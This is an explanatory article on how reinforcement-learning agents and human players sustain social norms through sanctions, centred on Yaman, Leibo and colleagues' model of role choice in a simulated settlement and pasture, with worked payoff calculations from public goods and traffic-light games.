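# How reinforcement-learning agents enforce norms by sanctioning one another, and how this changes the roles they choose

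## Necessary roles that pay badly, and who bears the cost of sanctions

In decentralised sanctioning, the members of a group reward and penalise one another's behaviour without a police force or other central enforcer. It matters most when a group needs someone to do a poorly rewarded job. Economists, evolutionary biologists and philosophers have long studied it as part of the theory of social norms. More recently, researchers have built it into simulations of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. The researchers want to know whether agents that each pursue their own reward can still divide up the work they all depend on.

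### A role that no agent learns to take

*The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) simulates a settlement whose members repeatedly choose between foraging, hunting, cleaning and soldiering. Each role is a kind of activity with its own payoff and its own effect on others. Foraging brings some food to anyone who tries it. Hunting brings more, but only if enough neighbours hunt at the same time. Cleaning brings nothing, although waste builds up without it and reduces everyone's food. The settlement also needs soldiers, whose payoff is as low as the cleaners'. When members learned only from their own payoffs, they all became foragers.

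The learning rule shows why. Each agent holds one number per role, an estimate Q of what that role pays, and after every step it corrects the number for the role it has just taken:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. The agent usually takes the role with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another.

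Suppose that foraging gives a reward of 2, that α is 0.1 and that all estimates start at zero. One attempt at foraging raises the estimate for foraging to 0.2, ten attempts raise it to about 1.3, and it keeps rising towards 2. The estimate for cleaning stays at zero however often the agent cleans. After a single foraging trip, the agent already prefers to forage, and it cleans again only when it is exploring.

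A cleaner's work helps its neighbours gather more food, which raises their estimates of foraging's value. Even when the cleaner goes back to foraging and gathers more because the ground is cleaner, the learning rule credits the extra food to foraging. In this model, waste only reduces harvests, so cleaners, who harvest nothing, are not even harmed by it. A better learner would not fill the role either, because it would only learn sooner that cleaning is unrewarding.

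Cleaning is thus a prosocial role, meaning that it benefits the group but earns the agent who takes it less reward than other roles would. The agents in the settlement face a social dilemma, because when each does what is best for itself, all of them end up worse off. The hunting grounds are empty for a different reason. Hunting would reward each hunter well, but only if at least five agents took it up at the same moment, which almost never happens when agents explore on their own.

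### Sanctions and where the reward goes

A sanction is a reward or penalty that one agent imposes on another because of what the other did or which role it took. A social norm is a pattern of sanctioning shared by the members of a group, so that they encourage and discourage the same things. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, a paper on cooperation between self-interested agents, treats norms as collective expectations that a society enforces, and adds that they can harm the society that has them. Norms in the narrower sense can also be harmful, because a group can sanction its members into a useless role as easily as into a useful one.

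Some sanctions change the agents' total reward, while a zero-sum sanction only moves reward from one agent to another. If a cleaner has eight foraging neighbours who each earn 2 on clean ground and give it 0.3, the cleaner receives 2.4, each forager keeps 1.7, and the nine agents together still have 16. The learning rule does not distinguish between sources of reward, so the cleaner's estimate for cleaning rises above its estimate for foraging, and it keeps choosing to clean. Yaman and colleagues use zero-sum sanctions. Penalties in their model are also transfers, because the agent that penalises another takes the resource for itself.

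A negative-sum sanction destroys reward, usually taking some from the punisher and more from the target. It suits the cleaning problem poorly because cleaning earns no reward. To make cleaning attractive by penalties alone, the group would have to wipe out every forager's reward to get one of them to clean. Such penalties work better where most members already behave as the group wants and only a few have to be deterred.

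Zero-sum sanctions don't reduce the group's total wealth, but they still cost the agents who impose them, so enforcing the norm becomes another role that benefits everyone and pays badly. A forager that withholds its payment of 0.3 has 2 instead of 1.7, and the ground stays just as clean because the remaining seven payments still give the cleaner 2.1. When a second forager does the same, the cleaner's income drops to 1.8, which is less than foraging pays, and the cleaner leaves.

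### The price of punishment in a public goods game

Economists have studied that second job mostly through penalties in the public goods game. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a stage to this game in which players can pay to punish one another. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) gives a typical set of rules. Four players start with 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6.

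| What happens | Free rider | Each contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | – | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | 80 |
| One free rides | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| One free rides, the others spend 4 in all on punishment | 32 | 22.67 on average | 100 |

A lone free rider earns 44 instead of 32. This gain of 12 is the same whatever the other three players contribute, because a player who keeps his 20 tokens loses only the 8 they would have returned to him.

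Next, players see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them. Each token spent removes three from the target, so cancelling the free rider's gain of 12 costs the punishers 4 in total. This leaves the group with 100 tokens at the end of the round, fewer than if no one had punished. The punishers can recover their tokens only in later rounds, if the group stays together and the free rider starts contributing. His 20 tokens would then return 8 to each of the others in every round, so even a contributor who had paid all 4 alone would come out ahead after one round. Pfattheicher and Keller reshuffled their groups after each round, so any benefit from a reformed free rider went to strangers.

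Even in a lasting group, each contributor does best if somebody else pays to punish the free rider. If all three contributors share the cost, they end the round with 22.67 each. If only two pay, at 2 apiece, they end with 22 each and the third keeps 24, while benefiting as much as they do from the free rider's improved behaviour. The third is a second-order free rider, who benefits from an enforced norm but leaves the cost of enforcing it to others. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) states that incentives that sustain a public good are costly to provide, which makes them another public good on which people can free ride.

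The penalty needed to deter a free rider depends on what the free rider compares. A reinforcement learner compares the payoffs of its own options. Once a penalty cuts the payoff from free riding to 32, the same as contributing would have brought, any further penalty makes contributing the better choice. In many evolutionary models, however, players copy whoever around them earns most, so they would still copy a punished free rider on 32 over a contributor on 22.67. To equalize all four payoffs, the three contributors would have to spend 2.5 each on punishment, leaving everyone with 21.5. A sanction that is sufficient for agents learning from their own experience can therefore fail among agents that imitate, so results from one kind of simulation may not hold in the other.

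*Punish, but not too hard* (2010) presents an evolutionary model in which players may or may not contribute and may or may not punish. When they meet in random groups, second-order free riders, who contribute but never punish, do better than contributors who punish, because they benefit from the deterrence without giving up any payoff to provide it. The punishers dwindle, and with nobody to deter them, the defectors take over. The outcome can differ when players sit in fixed positions and interact only with their neighbours, because punishing contributors can then form clusters away from the contributors who exploit them. Who interacts with whom can therefore matter as much as how hard anyone punishes.

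People do not follow this logic strictly. If punishing is a kind of cooperation, people who refuse to contribute should also refuse to punish. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) tested this prediction by first sorting participants into those who would match others' contributions and those who would give nothing regardless, then having them play a single round. Among participants who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57 per cent of the free riders paid to punish, compared with 44 per cent of the conditional cooperators. This comparison included only 46 people and the difference is well within chance, so the study cannot rule out a moderate gap in either direction. It is still evidence against a simple division between people who both contribute and punish and people who do neither. Agents that learn only from their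 own reward still face the problem that the arithmetic describes.

### Making enforcement compulsory

One answer is a metanorm, a norm that members must sanction violators or be sanctioned themselves. The idea is best known from Robert Axelrod's norms game of 1986. In the example above, the contributor who holds back saves 1.33 tokens, and the other two can cancel that saving by spending 0.44 between them, or 0.22 each. If one of them leaves the sanctioning to the other, he saves his 0.22, and cancelling that saving costs about 0.07. Each further level of enforcement costs much less than the one below it, which makes a metanorm easier to sustain than the norm it protects. But the cost never reaches zero, so a purely self-interested agent would still prefer not to sanction.

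In practice, groups may punish people for failing to punish much more harshly than this calculation requires. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, contributors who did not punish paid the same fine as defectors. This usually made punishment more expensive when players punished one another directly, because there were more people to punish. When players paid into a common punishment fund instead, a single tax covered both offences.

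Yaman and colleagues take the metanorm for granted. Their agents don't choose whether to sanction, because the group's norm determines it. This is a reasonable way to isolate how sanctions affect the choice of roles, but it rules out second-order free riders by assumption, so the model can't show whether self-interested agents would maintain the norm if they were free to stop sanctioning.

### Does a norm change the game or help players choose within it?

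In the examples so far, a norm works by changing the payoff of each choice. In the public goods game, a reliable penalty of more than 12 tokens makes contributing the better option. In the settlement, eight small payments do the same for cleaning. The players are then in effect playing a different game with different Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

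Much of the philosophical and economic literature instead treats a norm as shared knowledge that leads everyone to the same outcome in a game with several stable ones, without changing the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes such norms as equilibria that rest on self-fulfilling expectations. For example, drivers keep to the right because they expect each other to.

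Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, objects that only some norms work by picking out a Nash equilibrium. When two cars meet at a crossing with a traffic light, one driver sees "go" and the other sees "stop", and each does well to obey if the other does. The game without the light has no Nash equilibrium like this. The light makes possible a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive linked signals and no player can gain by ignoring their own. Gintis compares the norm to a choreographer who tells each dancer which step to take.

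In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) uses reinforcement-learning notation to model two drivers meeting at a crossing with a traffic light. He defines a norm as having two parts, a prescription of what a driver should do on seeing a signal and a description of what the other driver will do on seeing theirs. The drivers play the game of chicken. In a standard version, both earn 3 if both stop. If only one stops, the driver who goes earns 3.5 and the one who stops earns 1. If both go, they crash and earn nothing. The light shows red to both drivers with probability b and otherwise shows green to exactly one of them.

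A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so he goes, because going gives him 3.5 and stopping gives him 3. A driver who sees red cannot tell what the other sees. If the chance that the other also has red is p, his average payoff is 3p + (1 − p) if he stops and 3.5p if he goes. Stopping is at least as good when p is at most 2/3, which is the case when b is at most 1/2. Both drivers then obey the light out of self-interest, and no one has to enforce it. When b is higher, the other driver is also waiting at red often enough that running the light gives the better average payoff.

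With b at its limit of 1/2, each driver averages about 2.63, an eighth more than the 2.33 they get when both choose at random in the best proportions available without a signal. Puelma Touzel reports advantages of up to about 1.8 times, but only at the far edge of the range he considers, where the payoff for going when the other driver stops is 5 instead of 3.5. The signal also has to suit the game. When that payoff is 3.5, an ordinary traffic light that always gives exactly one driver green would give each driver an average of 2.25, slightly less than choosing at random.

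Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, treat norms as beliefs about events that have no inherent meaning, such as a light turning red, and ask which beliefs prevail. Puelma Touzel restates their theory, and in his version a norm spreads when its followers earn more than the population average and shrinks when they earn less. When double reds are frequent, nearly every starting mixture ends with everyone following the signal, but when they are rare, a sizeable share of starting points leads to the reverse convention of going on red and stopping on green.

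The reverse convention is worse for drivers. With the stronger temptation and b at 1/5, their average payoff is 2.4, compared with 3 under the normal convention, because double reds now cause crashes. Yet a single driver would lose by abandoning it while the others kept following it. The "fitness landscape" in the paper's title is this division of possible starting points between rival norms. A population can therefore stay with a poor norm because of its history, without anyone needing to enforce it.

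The two accounts apply to different kinds of role choice. A signal can only direct agents to a choice that is best for them given what they expect others to do. The game of chicken meets that condition, because giving way to a driver who keeps going is better than crashing. If each member of a settlement would rather clean than live in filth, cleaning is also a game of chicken, and a rota is enough. In Yaman and colleagues' settlement, however, cleaning earns the cleaner no reward whatever the others do, while foraging never earns less than that and usually earns more. Self-interested agents would not follow a rota there, or in a single round of the public goods game, where keeping their tokens is always worth 12 more than contributing them. Only a change in the payoffs would get them to clean or contribute. By contrast, hunting is already worthwhile for everyone once enough agents hunt,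 so a signal to start together could be enough, although sanctions might also get them to hunt.

Actual norms tend to mix the two. Gintis adds surveillance to his traffic-light example that is good enough that no driver gains by disobeying, so the example again relies on a penalty. He also allows for cases in which people lose by obeying. A police officer may lose more by reporting a friend than the reward for an honest report is worth, and a norm of honesty then holds only if officers are somewhat inclined to follow it even when they lose by it. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, a survey of this literature, doubts that a pure theory of rational choice can explain such motivation at all.

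Simple reward learners have no such inclination, so when a role earns no reward, others have to supply one. Yaman and colleagues therefore place their model closer to the first account. In their model, the other members in effect reward the cleaner for a service, which they can do only while they have rewards to give.

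## A model in which a group's norm decides who pays whom

In the settlement that Yaman and colleagues simulate, cleaners live on what their neighbours pay them, so whether anyone cleans depends on details such as who can afford to pay and who acts first. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 article, gives many of these details.

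The model has 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, one in each cell. Opposite edges join up, so every agent has eight neighbours, and it interacts only with them. Each time step has two stages. In Stage I, every agent picks a role and receives a payoff. In Stage II, the agents sanction their neighbours, which transfers some of that payoff between agents. Each agent then uses its reward after sanctioning to update its estimate of the value of the role it took.

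### Stage I: picking a role

Computer scientists call this kind of choice a K-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces K slot machines that pay at different rates and can find out which is best only by playing them. Here the machines are the roles an agent can choose, four in the settlement and three in a second game about grazing. The agents choose and learn by the same rule that led everyone in the settlement to forage, except that their reward now adds what they gained from sanctions and subtracts what they lost.

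Yaman and colleagues set the learning rate, α, to 0.1. If the pay for a role changes permanently, an agent's estimate of it moves halfway to the new level after about seven tries. A cleaner can keep cleaning through an occasional unpaid step, because a single reward of zero lowers its estimate by only a tenth. An agent updates its estimate for a role only when it tries that role, so one that has given up cleaning does not learn that its neighbours have begun to pay cleaners until it happens to explore cleaning again.

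In the preprint, Yaman and colleagues also test other learning rates. Norms that worked at 0.1 mostly worked at 0.01 too, but more slowly. At 0.5 they often did worse, which the researchers attribute to agents settling on a poor arrangement before exploring enough. When they searched for norms specifically for fast or slow learners, they found ones that did about as well as the originals. A norm that suits one kind of learner may therefore need adjusting for another.

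The agents never copy a neighbour who earns more, so the model avoids the problem that imitation creates for punishment. They can also change roles at every step. Yaman and colleagues suggest that a step could represent a week or a month, though they also compare choosing a role to hunting one day and gathering the next. They think models with lifelong roles better suit careers such as medicine or law, which take years of training.

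### Payoffs in the settlement

If all 100 agents in the settlement hunt, and there is no waste or danger of attack, each earns 6, the most the group can achieve. But hunting needs a group of five or more, which exploring agents rarely form. Suppose that everyone has settled on foraging, the chance of exploring, ε, is 0.1, and exploring agents choose among the four roles at random. Then the chance that five or more agents in a given block of nine try hunting in the same step is about one in a million.

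Waste builds up in every cell by a constant amount τ per step until it reaches a maximum, wa. It is then subtracted from what the agent in that cell would otherwise have earned, r′, but cannot push the payoff below zero:

d(t+1) = min(wa, d(t) + τ)

r = max(0, r′ − d)

If wa is 6, an agent whose neighbours never clean eventually earns nothing, even from a successful hunt. A cleaner sets τ to zero throughout its neighbourhood. Taken literally, this rule stops waste from accumulating but does not remove existing waste, so cleaning early is worth more than cleaning late.

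Attackers strike each cell with probability P at every step and take the whole payoff of the agent there. A single soldier in the neighbourhood prevents this.

Yaman and colleagues run the game in five versions:

| Version | Maximum waste (wa) | Chance of attack (P) |
|---|---|---|
| No waste, no attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Waste only | 6 | 0 |
| Attacks only | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate waste and attacks | 3.2 | 0.5 |
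| Full waste and attacks | 6 | 1 |

In the moderate version, once waste has reached its maximum, a successful hunter with no cleaner or soldier nearby ends a quiet step with 2.8. It loses that in half of all steps, so it averages 1.4, compared with 6 if its neighbours include both a cleaner and a soldier. Filling these roles benefits the group greatly but leaves it with fewer hunters. In the version with waste only, each cleaner can keep the ground clean for at most eight others. Even with ideal spacing, at most 88 of the 100 agents could hunt on clean ground, giving a group average of 5.28.

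### Payoffs on the common pasture

In the second game, the agents are considerate herders, greedy herders and workers. Each cell starts with a stock of grass, D, and herders feed their animals from randomly chosen cells in their neighbourhood. A herder's payoff is the amount of grass its animals eat, and greedy herders take more per step than considerate ones. Workers take no grass and receive no payoff, but grass grows faster in the cells they occupy.

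The grass regrows according to the logistic equation, a standard description of growth in a limited space:

dD/dt = (c + w) × (1 − D/K) × D

K is the most grass a cell can hold, c is the natural growth rate and w is the extra growth rate a worker adds, which is zero in cells without one. Grass grows slowly when there is little left to spread and when the cell is nearly full. If K is 100 and c is 0.5, a cell with 50 units of grass grows by 12.5 units per unit of time, while a cell with 10 or 90 grows by only 4.5. If w is 0.5, a worker doubles these figures. Herders can therefore take the most grass without depleting it by keeping the stock near half of K.

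A cell with no grass stays bare for the rest of the agents' lifetime, because the equation gives zero growth when D is zero. Agents that learn only from their own payoffs overgraze, because greedy herding gives the highest payoff as long as there is grass. Their estimates stop favouring it only when the pasture is nearly gone, which is too late. A considerate herder cannot protect the grass alone, because any greedy neighbour can eat what it leaves.

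The five versions of this game differ in their values of c and w. In one version both are zero, which makes lasting use of the pasture impossible. In two others, one value is 0.5 and the other is zero. In the last two, both are 0.27 or both are 0.5. Every trial of a new norm starts with fresh grass, so the search for norms can learn from a trial that ruined the pasture, even though the agents who ruined it cannot.

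### Stage II: paying and taking

The group's norm is a table of numbers, with a row and a column for each role. Each number, s, is the sanction that an agent in the row's role imposes on a neighbour in the column's role. Yaman and colleagues read each number as a rule of the form "X ought to encourage Y" or "X ought to discourage Y". Four roles allow 16 rules and three roles allow nine. Positive numbers stand for encouragement, negative numbers for discouragement, and zero for no rule, although a figure caption in the published article reverses the signs.

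Both kinds of sanction move reward between the same two agents, but in opposite directions:

| Rule | Sanctioning agent | Neighbour | Who must be able to afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage by 0.60 | loses 0.60 | gains 0.60 | sanctioning agent |
| Discourage by 0.60 | gains 0.60 | loses 0.60 | neighbour |

An agent encourages a neighbour by paying it and discourages a neighbour by taking from it. Discouragement therefore profits the agent who imposes it, whereas punishment in the public goods game costs the punisher. If these agents could choose whether to sanction, they would have a reason to stop paying their neighbours but no reason to stop taking from them.

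For the agents' learning, however, it makes little difference whether reward moves as a gift or as a penalty. A rule that hunters encourage cleaners by 0.60 and a rule that cleaners discourage hunters by 0.60 both move 0.60 from a hunter to a neighbouring cleaner. Both also require the hunter to have the 0.60. If s(a, b) is the sanction that role a imposes on role b, and both agents can pay in full, the net amount that passes from an agent in role a to a neighbour in role b is

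s(a, b) − s(b, a)

Several norms can therefore produce the same incomes. When two neighbours have the same role, the two terms are equal and cancel. If two hunters each give the other 1, for example, neither gains or loses, so a rule about how hunters treat each other has an effect only when one of them cannot pay.

The agents cannot refuse to sanction, hold back part of a payment, or take more than the norm allows. They see all eight neighbours' roles without error, and monitoring them does not reduce an agent's reward. Because the amounts depend only on the two agents' roles, no agent can single out a particular neighbour or retaliate for something it did in an earlier step. Yaman and colleagues see this as an advantage because it allows impartial norms like those in some human societies.

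An agent can still escape an obligation by changing its role. If hunters must pay cleaners, an agent that stops hunting no longer has to pay, but it also loses the rewards of hunting. The estimated value of hunting comes to reflect what hunters keep after their payments. If the norm sets those payments too high, agents will therefore stop hunting, even though none of them can break the rule while they hunt.

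### What an agent can afford

An agent can encourage a neighbour only if it has enough reward to give, and it cannot take reward from a neighbour that has none. Its enforcement budget is the reward it holds when it sanctions. This includes reward it has just received from another neighbour in the same step, but nothing from earlier steps.

The agents act in random order, and each goes through its neighbours in random order. In one of the norms that the simulation produced, hunters encourage cleaners by 0.60 and discourage foragers by 1.45. Suppose a hunter with 6 is next to a cleaner with 0 and a forager with 2. The hunter gives 0.60 to the cleaner and takes 1.45 from the forager. If we ignore everyone else, the hunter ends with 6.85, the cleaner with 0.60 and the forager with 0.55, so the total is still 8.

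Now suppose attackers have just taken the hunter's 6. If the hunter deals with the forager first, it takes 1.45 and can then pay the cleaner, which leaves it with 0.85. If it deals with the cleaner first, it has nothing to give, so the cleaner goes unpaid even though the hunter ends the step with 1.45. Only the order differs between the two cases, not the norm or the roles. Yaman and colleagues also tried a fixed order of neighbours but preferred a random one, so that the results would not depend on who always came first.

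In the pseudocode, an agent that cannot pay a transfer in full pays nothing. An agent that holds 0.50 and owes 0.60 keeps its 0.50, and a forager with 1.40 avoids a penalty of 1.45. A harsher penalty can therefore have less effect in practice, because more of its targets hold too little to pay it.

This description follows the explanation in the article's text. The pseudocode in the preprint reverses the comparison, so that an agent pays only if the payment is at least as large as what it holds. Under that rule, a hunter with 6 could not pay a cleaner 0.60, but a hunter with nothing could, and would end up with −0.60. This contradicts the article's statement that sanctions cannot reduce reward below zero, and cleaners would lose their income just when hunters were doing well. The version in the text is almost certainly the intended one, but confirming this would require checking the MATLAB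 code that Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023) released with their data for *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*.

A rule stays in the norm even when agents are too poor to follow it. Hunters who have nothing stop paying cleaners, but they start again as soon as they have food. Rules about soldiers can likewise stay in the norm while there are no soldiers, and apply once one appears. Other models directly study the larger problem of what happens to a group when too few of its members can pay.

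### How the group finds its norm

A search procedure separate from the agents sets the norm by changing its table of numbers and keeping the changes that help the group. The agents do not propose, learn or vote on the norm. The search starts with a random norm whose values lie between −6 and 6. In the settlement, this first norm has on average eight of the 16 possible rules.

The procedure then copies the norm and changes the copy in one or more of three ways. It can add random noise to the existing sanctions, add a rule where there was none, or delete a rule. A new rule gets a random value, usually between −2 and 2. Each kind of change has its own probability. The procedure also removes rules that no agent ever applied, so a dormant rule can last only if it is sometimes needed during a lifetime.

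To test the new norm, the simulation lets a group of agents live under it for a full lifetime of learning. It repeats this several times and averages the results, because random exploration and the random order of sanctions make any single run unreliable. The average excludes the part of each lifetime before a set cut-off. The new norm replaces the old one if it scores better. Otherwise, the group keeps the old norm and tries another variation. The search ends after a set number of rounds.

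The score, or fitness, of a norm S is

F(S) = R − λ × (number of rules in S)

R is the average payoff in the group and λ is the penalty for each rule. Sanctions only move reward between agents, so they cancel out in R. A norm scores well only if it leads agents into roles that produce more food or protect more of it. How evenly the group shares its income does not itself affect the score, so a norm that leaves cleaners barely better off than foragers scores the same as one that makes them much better off, provided that the agents learn the same roles.

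Yaman and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing each rule. Children and newcomers learn simple norms more easily, so simple norms are more likely to survive from one generation to the next. Complicated norms may also take more resources to maintain, and the paper cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that the resources consumed by growing complexity helped to bring down ancient empires. The penalty per rule, λ, is 0.2 in the main simulations, so a rule survives in the long run only if it raises the average payoff by more than 0.2 per agent, about 3 per cent of what a successful hunter earns. When λ is zero, useless rules carry no penalty and can stay.

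The price depends on the number of rules in a norm, not the size of the sanctions. Yaman and colleagues considered charging for the total amount of sanctioning, but this could have left norms with many rules with tiny sanctions. They also rejected charging for the number of roles a norm mentions, because a norm could then have many rules about a few roles. The preprint's pseudocode charges each new norm for the number of rules in the norm it would replace. This looks like another misprint, since it doesn't match the formula in the text.

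Yaman and colleagues tested how much the search's own settings mattered. They tried 81 combinations of how often and how strongly to alter the sanctions and how often to add and delete rules, running each 30 times in the settlement with full waste and certain attacks. The best combination did not do significantly better than the 20 or so ranked just below it, so success there did not depend on one particular choice of settings. Searches generally did well if they made large changes rarely or small changes often, and if they added rules more readily than they deleted them. The test covered only one of the ten environments.

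Yaman and colleagues interpret the search as cultural group selection, in which groups with better norms prosper and their norms spread. But they simulate only one group and compare its current norm with a possible replacement, so the model has no competition between groups and no migration that could bring in other norms. The interpretation holds only if selection is stronger between groups than within them, which requires, among other things, that the groups stay sufficiently separate.

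To support this assumption, Yaman and colleagues cite 2019 work by Jane Wang and colleagues that combined reinforcement learning with evolution in a similar way. In that work, evolution shaped what each agent found rewarding, and rewards that encouraged altruism evolved only with selection between groups. This result supports the claim that group selection is needed, but it does not show that real groups meet the conditions for it. Yaman and colleagues regard the group level as essential to their model. If norms evolved within individuals, each individual could drop a rule that put it at a disadvantage, so norms could not lead agents to take roles with lower rewards than the alternatives.

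## Which norms evolved in the model, and how they changed role choice

Yaman and colleagues ran 30 independent searches for norms in each of the ten versions of their two games, with a penalty of 0.2 per rule. In most versions, the searches produced short, similar norms, and agents under these norms took up the roles their environment required. With no waste and no attacks, everyone hunted and the average payoff reached its maximum of 6. With waste, some agents became cleaners, and with attacks, some became soldiers. They spread out across the grid, so the areas they served overlapped little.

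### Comparison with other learners

To judge these results, Yaman and colleagues ran three kinds of learner without sanctions. They differed only in what counted as an agent's reward:

reward = Ω × (average payoff of its neighbours) + (1 − Ω) × (its own payoff)

Selfish agents have Ω = 0, half-altruists 0.5 and altruists 1. A further comparison replaced learning with a genetic algorithm, a search method that recombines and mutates good solutions. It gave each cell a fixed role and looked for the layout with the highest average payoff. The settlement has 4¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, too many to try them all, but the algorithm can change the role in one cell while holding the others constant, and its agents lose no payoff to trial and error.

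In both games, the fixed layouts did best, followed by the groups with sanctions, then both kinds of altruist, and finally the selfish agents.

Altruists fall short even though the game is about helping one's neighbours, probably because an altruist's reward depends little on its own role. Suppose that an altruist's eight neighbours are all hunting successfully on clean, safe ground. It receives a reward of 6 whether it hunts, forages or does something useless, so it has no reason to settle on hunting. A sanction, by contrast, goes to a particular agent because of the role it has just taken, so the learning rule can use it as a signal.

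The comparison favours sanctions in one respect, because the search had fitted each norm to its environment over many trial lifetimes, while the altruists had only their own lifetime to learn. The ranking therefore shows how well learners can do under a well-chosen norm, but not that a group with arbitrary sanctions would outperform a group of altruists.

### How one rule gets everyone hunting

In the version with no waste or attacks, each of the 30 searches ended with a single rule, in which either hunters discouraged foragers or foragers encouraged hunters. Both rules moved reward from foragers to hunters, in amounts ranging from 0.03 to nearly 2.9.

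A lone hunter catches nothing, but the rule still rewards it for hunting. An agent that hunts alone among eight foragers collects a transfer from each of them. If the transfer is 0.96, as in one of the listed norms, the hunter receives 7.68. That is much more than it would get by foraging, assuming that foraging earns a reward of 3. This figure is a guess, but it fits the listed norms, none of which takes more than 2.88 from a forager. The hunter's neighbours discover the same thing when they explore, and soon five of them are hunting together and catching food.

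On these assumptions, hunting alone beats foraging when the transfer exceeds 3/8, or 0.375. Nine of the ten norms listed for this version have transfers above that threshold, as do all 27 listed for the next three versions of the settlement. The exception, at 0.14, and the smallest reported value, 0.03, must work in some other way. Perhaps they make hunting the better choice only where a hunting party has already formed by chance, for example early in a lifetime, before agents have settled into foraging.

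Once every agent hunts, the transfers almost stop because there are no foragers left to take part in them. They start again only when an agent happens to explore foraging.

### What hunters pay cleaners and soldiers

In the harder versions, the searches kept this rule and added others. The earlier example, in which hunters take from foragers and give to cleaners, comes from the version with waste only. The amounts in the table come from the preprint's supplement, which lists examples of the norms that emerged. These amounts combine giving and taking, since both move the same reward.

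| Version of the settlement | From a forager to a hunter | From a hunter to a cleaner | From a hunter to a soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waste, no attacks | 0.14–2.88 | – | – |
| Waste only | 0.93–2.74 | 0.57–0.64 | – |
| Attacks only | 0.47–2.81 | – | 0.19–0.34 |
| Moderate waste and attacks (six of seven norms) | 0.64–2.28 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.31–0.42 |

In the version with waste only, cleaners received nearly the same amount of reward from hunters under all ten listed norms, although the searches had begun from unrelated random norms. In six, hunters gave the reward by encouraging cleaners (0.57 to 0.63), and in the other four, cleaners took it by discouraging hunters (0.61 to 0.64).

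Yaman and colleagues do not derive this price, but an idealised calculation comes close to it. Suppose that a cleaner has eight hunting neighbours who earn 6 each, that each of them pays it s, and that none of them has another cleaner nearby. The cleaner earns as much as a hunter when

8s = 6 − s

which gives an s of about 0.67. The evolved payments are slightly lower. At 0.6 the cleaner receives 4.8 and each hunter keeps 5.4.

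The cleaner does not switch to hunting, even though hunting offers a higher reward when there is no waste. An agent compares the roles open to it in its own cell, and hunting there yields less when nobody cleans. If the only cleaner in a neighbourhood goes hunting, it gets 6 minus the loss from built-up waste. Cleaning yields 4.8, so it is the better choice once waste reduces the harvest by more than 1.2.

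A hunter that already has a cleaner nearby earns 5.4. If it switched to cleaning, it would collect 0.6 from each of its seven remaining hunting neighbours, or 4.2 in total. At this payment, cleaning is attractive where the ground is dirty but not where another agent keeps it clean, which would help explain why the cleaners spread out. If the payment were above 0.75, hunters would gain by cleaning ground that is already clean. At 0.3, they would prefer to clean only if waste reduced a harvest by more than 3.6. A payment somewhat below 0.75 gets cleaners to work early without attracting too many of them. The calculation ignores exploration and any waste left from before the cleaner started, so it can explain only the approximate size of the payment.

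Soldiers are paid less than cleaners. Where attacks are certain, each hunter pays a soldier between 0.19 and 0.34, so a soldier with eight hunting neighbours receives between 1.5 and 2.7, while each hunter keeps more than 5.6. Soldiers may accept less because they lose more by leaving their role. A cleaner who switches to hunting does well for a while because waste takes time to accumulate. But a soldier who leaves its neighbourhood undefended has its whole catch stolen in the same step, so it is better off staying for almost any payment.

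The version with moderate waste and attacks is a check on this explanation. Attackers come only half the time, so an undefended hunter on clean ground averages 3 instead of 0, and a soldier with eight paying neighbours needs about 0.375 from each to earn as much. Under six of the seven listed norms, soldiers receive between 0.31 and 0.42 from each hunter. They therefore earn more per hunter where attacks are rarer, though we would expect them to earn less if their pay reflected the danger they avert.

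The same reasoning doesn't explain how much cleaners are paid in that version. Waste does less harm there, so hunting without a cleaner is more tempting and hunters should have to pay cleaners more, yet they pay less than in the version with heavy waste. In the seventh listed norm, which is even stranger, cleaners take 5.29 from each hunter, hunters take 2.73 back, and hunters give soldiers 3.84. Hunters with 6 can't pay both cleaners and soldiers in full, so who gets paid depends largely on the order in which the agents act.

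These norms leave lasting differences in income. Yaman and colleagues found that agents settle into stable roles, so the same ones go on cleaning or soldiering. A soldier may earn less than half as much as a hunter, and the search for norms does not correct this. The researchers therefore suggest using the model to study social stratification. An earlier model of stratification by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd relied on people copying one another, but here agents only need to learn from their own rewards and sanctions.

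### Fines in a chain of roles

In the settlement, then, the reward a role must offer depends on what the agent could earn otherwise and on how much it suffers if nobody does the job. *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional linear division of labour* (Nirjhor and Nakamaru, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a production chain in which each role has its own large population. One player from each population takes part at a time. A cooperator receives the product from the previous player, works on it at a cost x and passes it on. A defector takes the product and does nothing, which stops the chain and causes everybody in it a loss g. Nirjhor and Nakamaru assume that g is smaller than x, so a player loses less by defecting than by cooperating.

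Players copy others in the same role who earn more. If p is the share of cooperators in a role, it changes according to the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

Without sanctions, the players in the first role end up defecting and no work gets done. In one remedy, a supervisor catches a defector with probability ρ and imposes a fine f, so that defecting costs ρf on average. Once everyone cooperates, they continue to do so if, in every role,

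ρf + g > x

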